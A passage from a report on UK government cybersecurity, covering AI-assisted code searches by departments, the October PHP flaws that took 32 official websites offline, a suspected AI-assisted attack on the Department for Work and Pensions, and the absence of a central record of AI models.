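The remedy depends on where most of the serious flaws belong. If they belong in the first row, the government needs to search more repositories, and if they belong in the third, it needs more developers. Many flaws in the second row would be the worst outcome for the hackathon designs, because departments would have reason to distrust a clean result.

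The public sector is also much larger than 18 departments. The National Audit Office reported in *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly* that in 2024 the government did not have enough oversight of cyber resilience in the wider public sector. Departments are responsible for the public bodies in their areas, but they told the government's security group that they lacked the money, staff and means of oversight to understand and improve those bodies' security. An outside researcher or an attacker can search a department and a small agency on the same afternoon.

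### The PHP flaws of October

The October flaws in PHP, which AI reportedly helped to find, exposed a different weakness in the government's approach. A website written in PHP needs a program on the server, also called PHP, to run its code. A flaw in that program can put a website at risk even if the site's developers have made no mistakes.

Details of the PHP flaw leaked before the fix was ready, so PHP's developers had to rush it out. Amazon, which runs one of the largest cloud services, saw attempted attacks afterwards. BriefTea's *32 UK government websites taken offline over serious flaw in PHP code*, which summarises a report in *The Guardian*, says the government took 32 websites offline. *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings* (McElroy, 2026) reports that Baroness Lloyd told the House of Lords on 22 October that this was to protect data. The BBC and local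 councils were also hurrying to protect their services. Also on 22 October, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said there were "no indications" of an intrusion.

A search of the departments' own code couldn't have prevented this. Suppose the permit service runs on PHP, and in May an agent reads every line of its repository. The agent might find the missing check on the permit page, but it wouldn't find the PHP flaw, because PHP's own code isn't in the repository. The council or its hosting company installed PHP on the server separately.

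A scanner would have done no better in May, because these flaws were not yet on the lists of unsafe versions that Trivy uses. Once the flaws were public, Trivy could have helped, but only if the repository recorded which version of PHP the server used. Automatic updates can't help either until somebody has written a fix.

Making the permit code private wouldn't have helped either, because an attacker with a working method could try it on every PHP website they could find without reading its code.

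Taking a website offline is a crude but reasonable defence when attackers may already know how to exploit the flaw and the department hasn't yet installed the fix. Residents can't renew their permits for a day or two, but the council can extend the old ones. A department couldn't take a benefits payment system offline so readily.

To act quickly, a department needs to know where it uses PHP. Suppose it runs 300 websites. With an up-to-date list of the software on each server, someone can find the affected sites in minutes. Without one, checking them all takes 50 hours at ten minutes a site, and the sites that nobody remembers don't get checked. In October, tracking software was probably more useful than a hackathon, but it was one of the basic practices that the reviews of 2023–24 had found to be poorly developed.

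The government could also use its AI tools to search shared software such as PHP, whose source code is public, in the same way as a department's repository. Fixing a serious flaw there would help far more than fixing one in a single web page, since it would protect every website that installs the fix. Anthropic and its partners did this kind of work in Project Glasswing. But a department can't release a new version of PHP itself. It would have to report the flaw privately and wait for PHP's developers to fix it, and private reports can leak, as happened in October.

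Security tools are shared software too. The ControlPlane post about Mythos also discusses an attack that compromised Trivy, a scanner that Aqua Security maintains. One hackathon team used Trivy, although GC3 did not report any problem with it. A compromised scanner can be worse than an outdated component, because teams often run scanners automatically on a machine that also holds the keys for releasing code.

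### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

In late November, attackers targeted the Department for Work and Pensions, which holds records on a large part of the population because it pays the state pension and most working-age benefits. They are suspected, but not known, to have used AI. The Prime Minister ordered a review.

Investigators often find it hard to tell whether an attacker used AI. A server's log may record the commands an intruder ran, but it looks much the same whether a person or an agent chose them. Speed is one clue, because a person couldn't type hundreds of varied and sensible commands in a few minutes, though attackers have used fast automatic scripts for decades. Better evidence might come from instructions left on a computer that the police seize, or from a model provider's records if the attacker used a commercial model. An attacker who ran a downloadable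 model on their own computer would leave no such records.

How the attackers got in is not yet known, so it is too early to call the attack a failure of the code searches. They may have used a stolen password or a weakness in a supplier's system, and searching the department's code would reveal neither. The department may not have been one of the 18. If the review traces the attack to a flaw in code that the programme had already searched, that would be much more serious for the programme than anything ControlPlane found.

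### No central record of AI models

A minister, when asked, said the government keeps no central record of the AI models that departments use. Individual departments may well keep their own. GC3 gave the hackathon teams their access, so it presumably knows which models it supplied for the pilot.

The lack of a central record causes much the same difficulty as not knowing which servers run PHP. When the US government cut off foreign access to Fable and Mythos in June, officials would have had to ask each department to find out which British services had lost a model. They would have to ask again if a supplier admitted that someone had stolen its customers' data.

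A record of the code searches would also help departments decide what to do next. Different models tend to find different flaws, as they did in Echo's test, so a department that searched its code in May would probably gain more from trying another model than from running the first again. To do that, its staff need to know which model they used. They could keep a simple table listing the repository, code version, model and date of each search.
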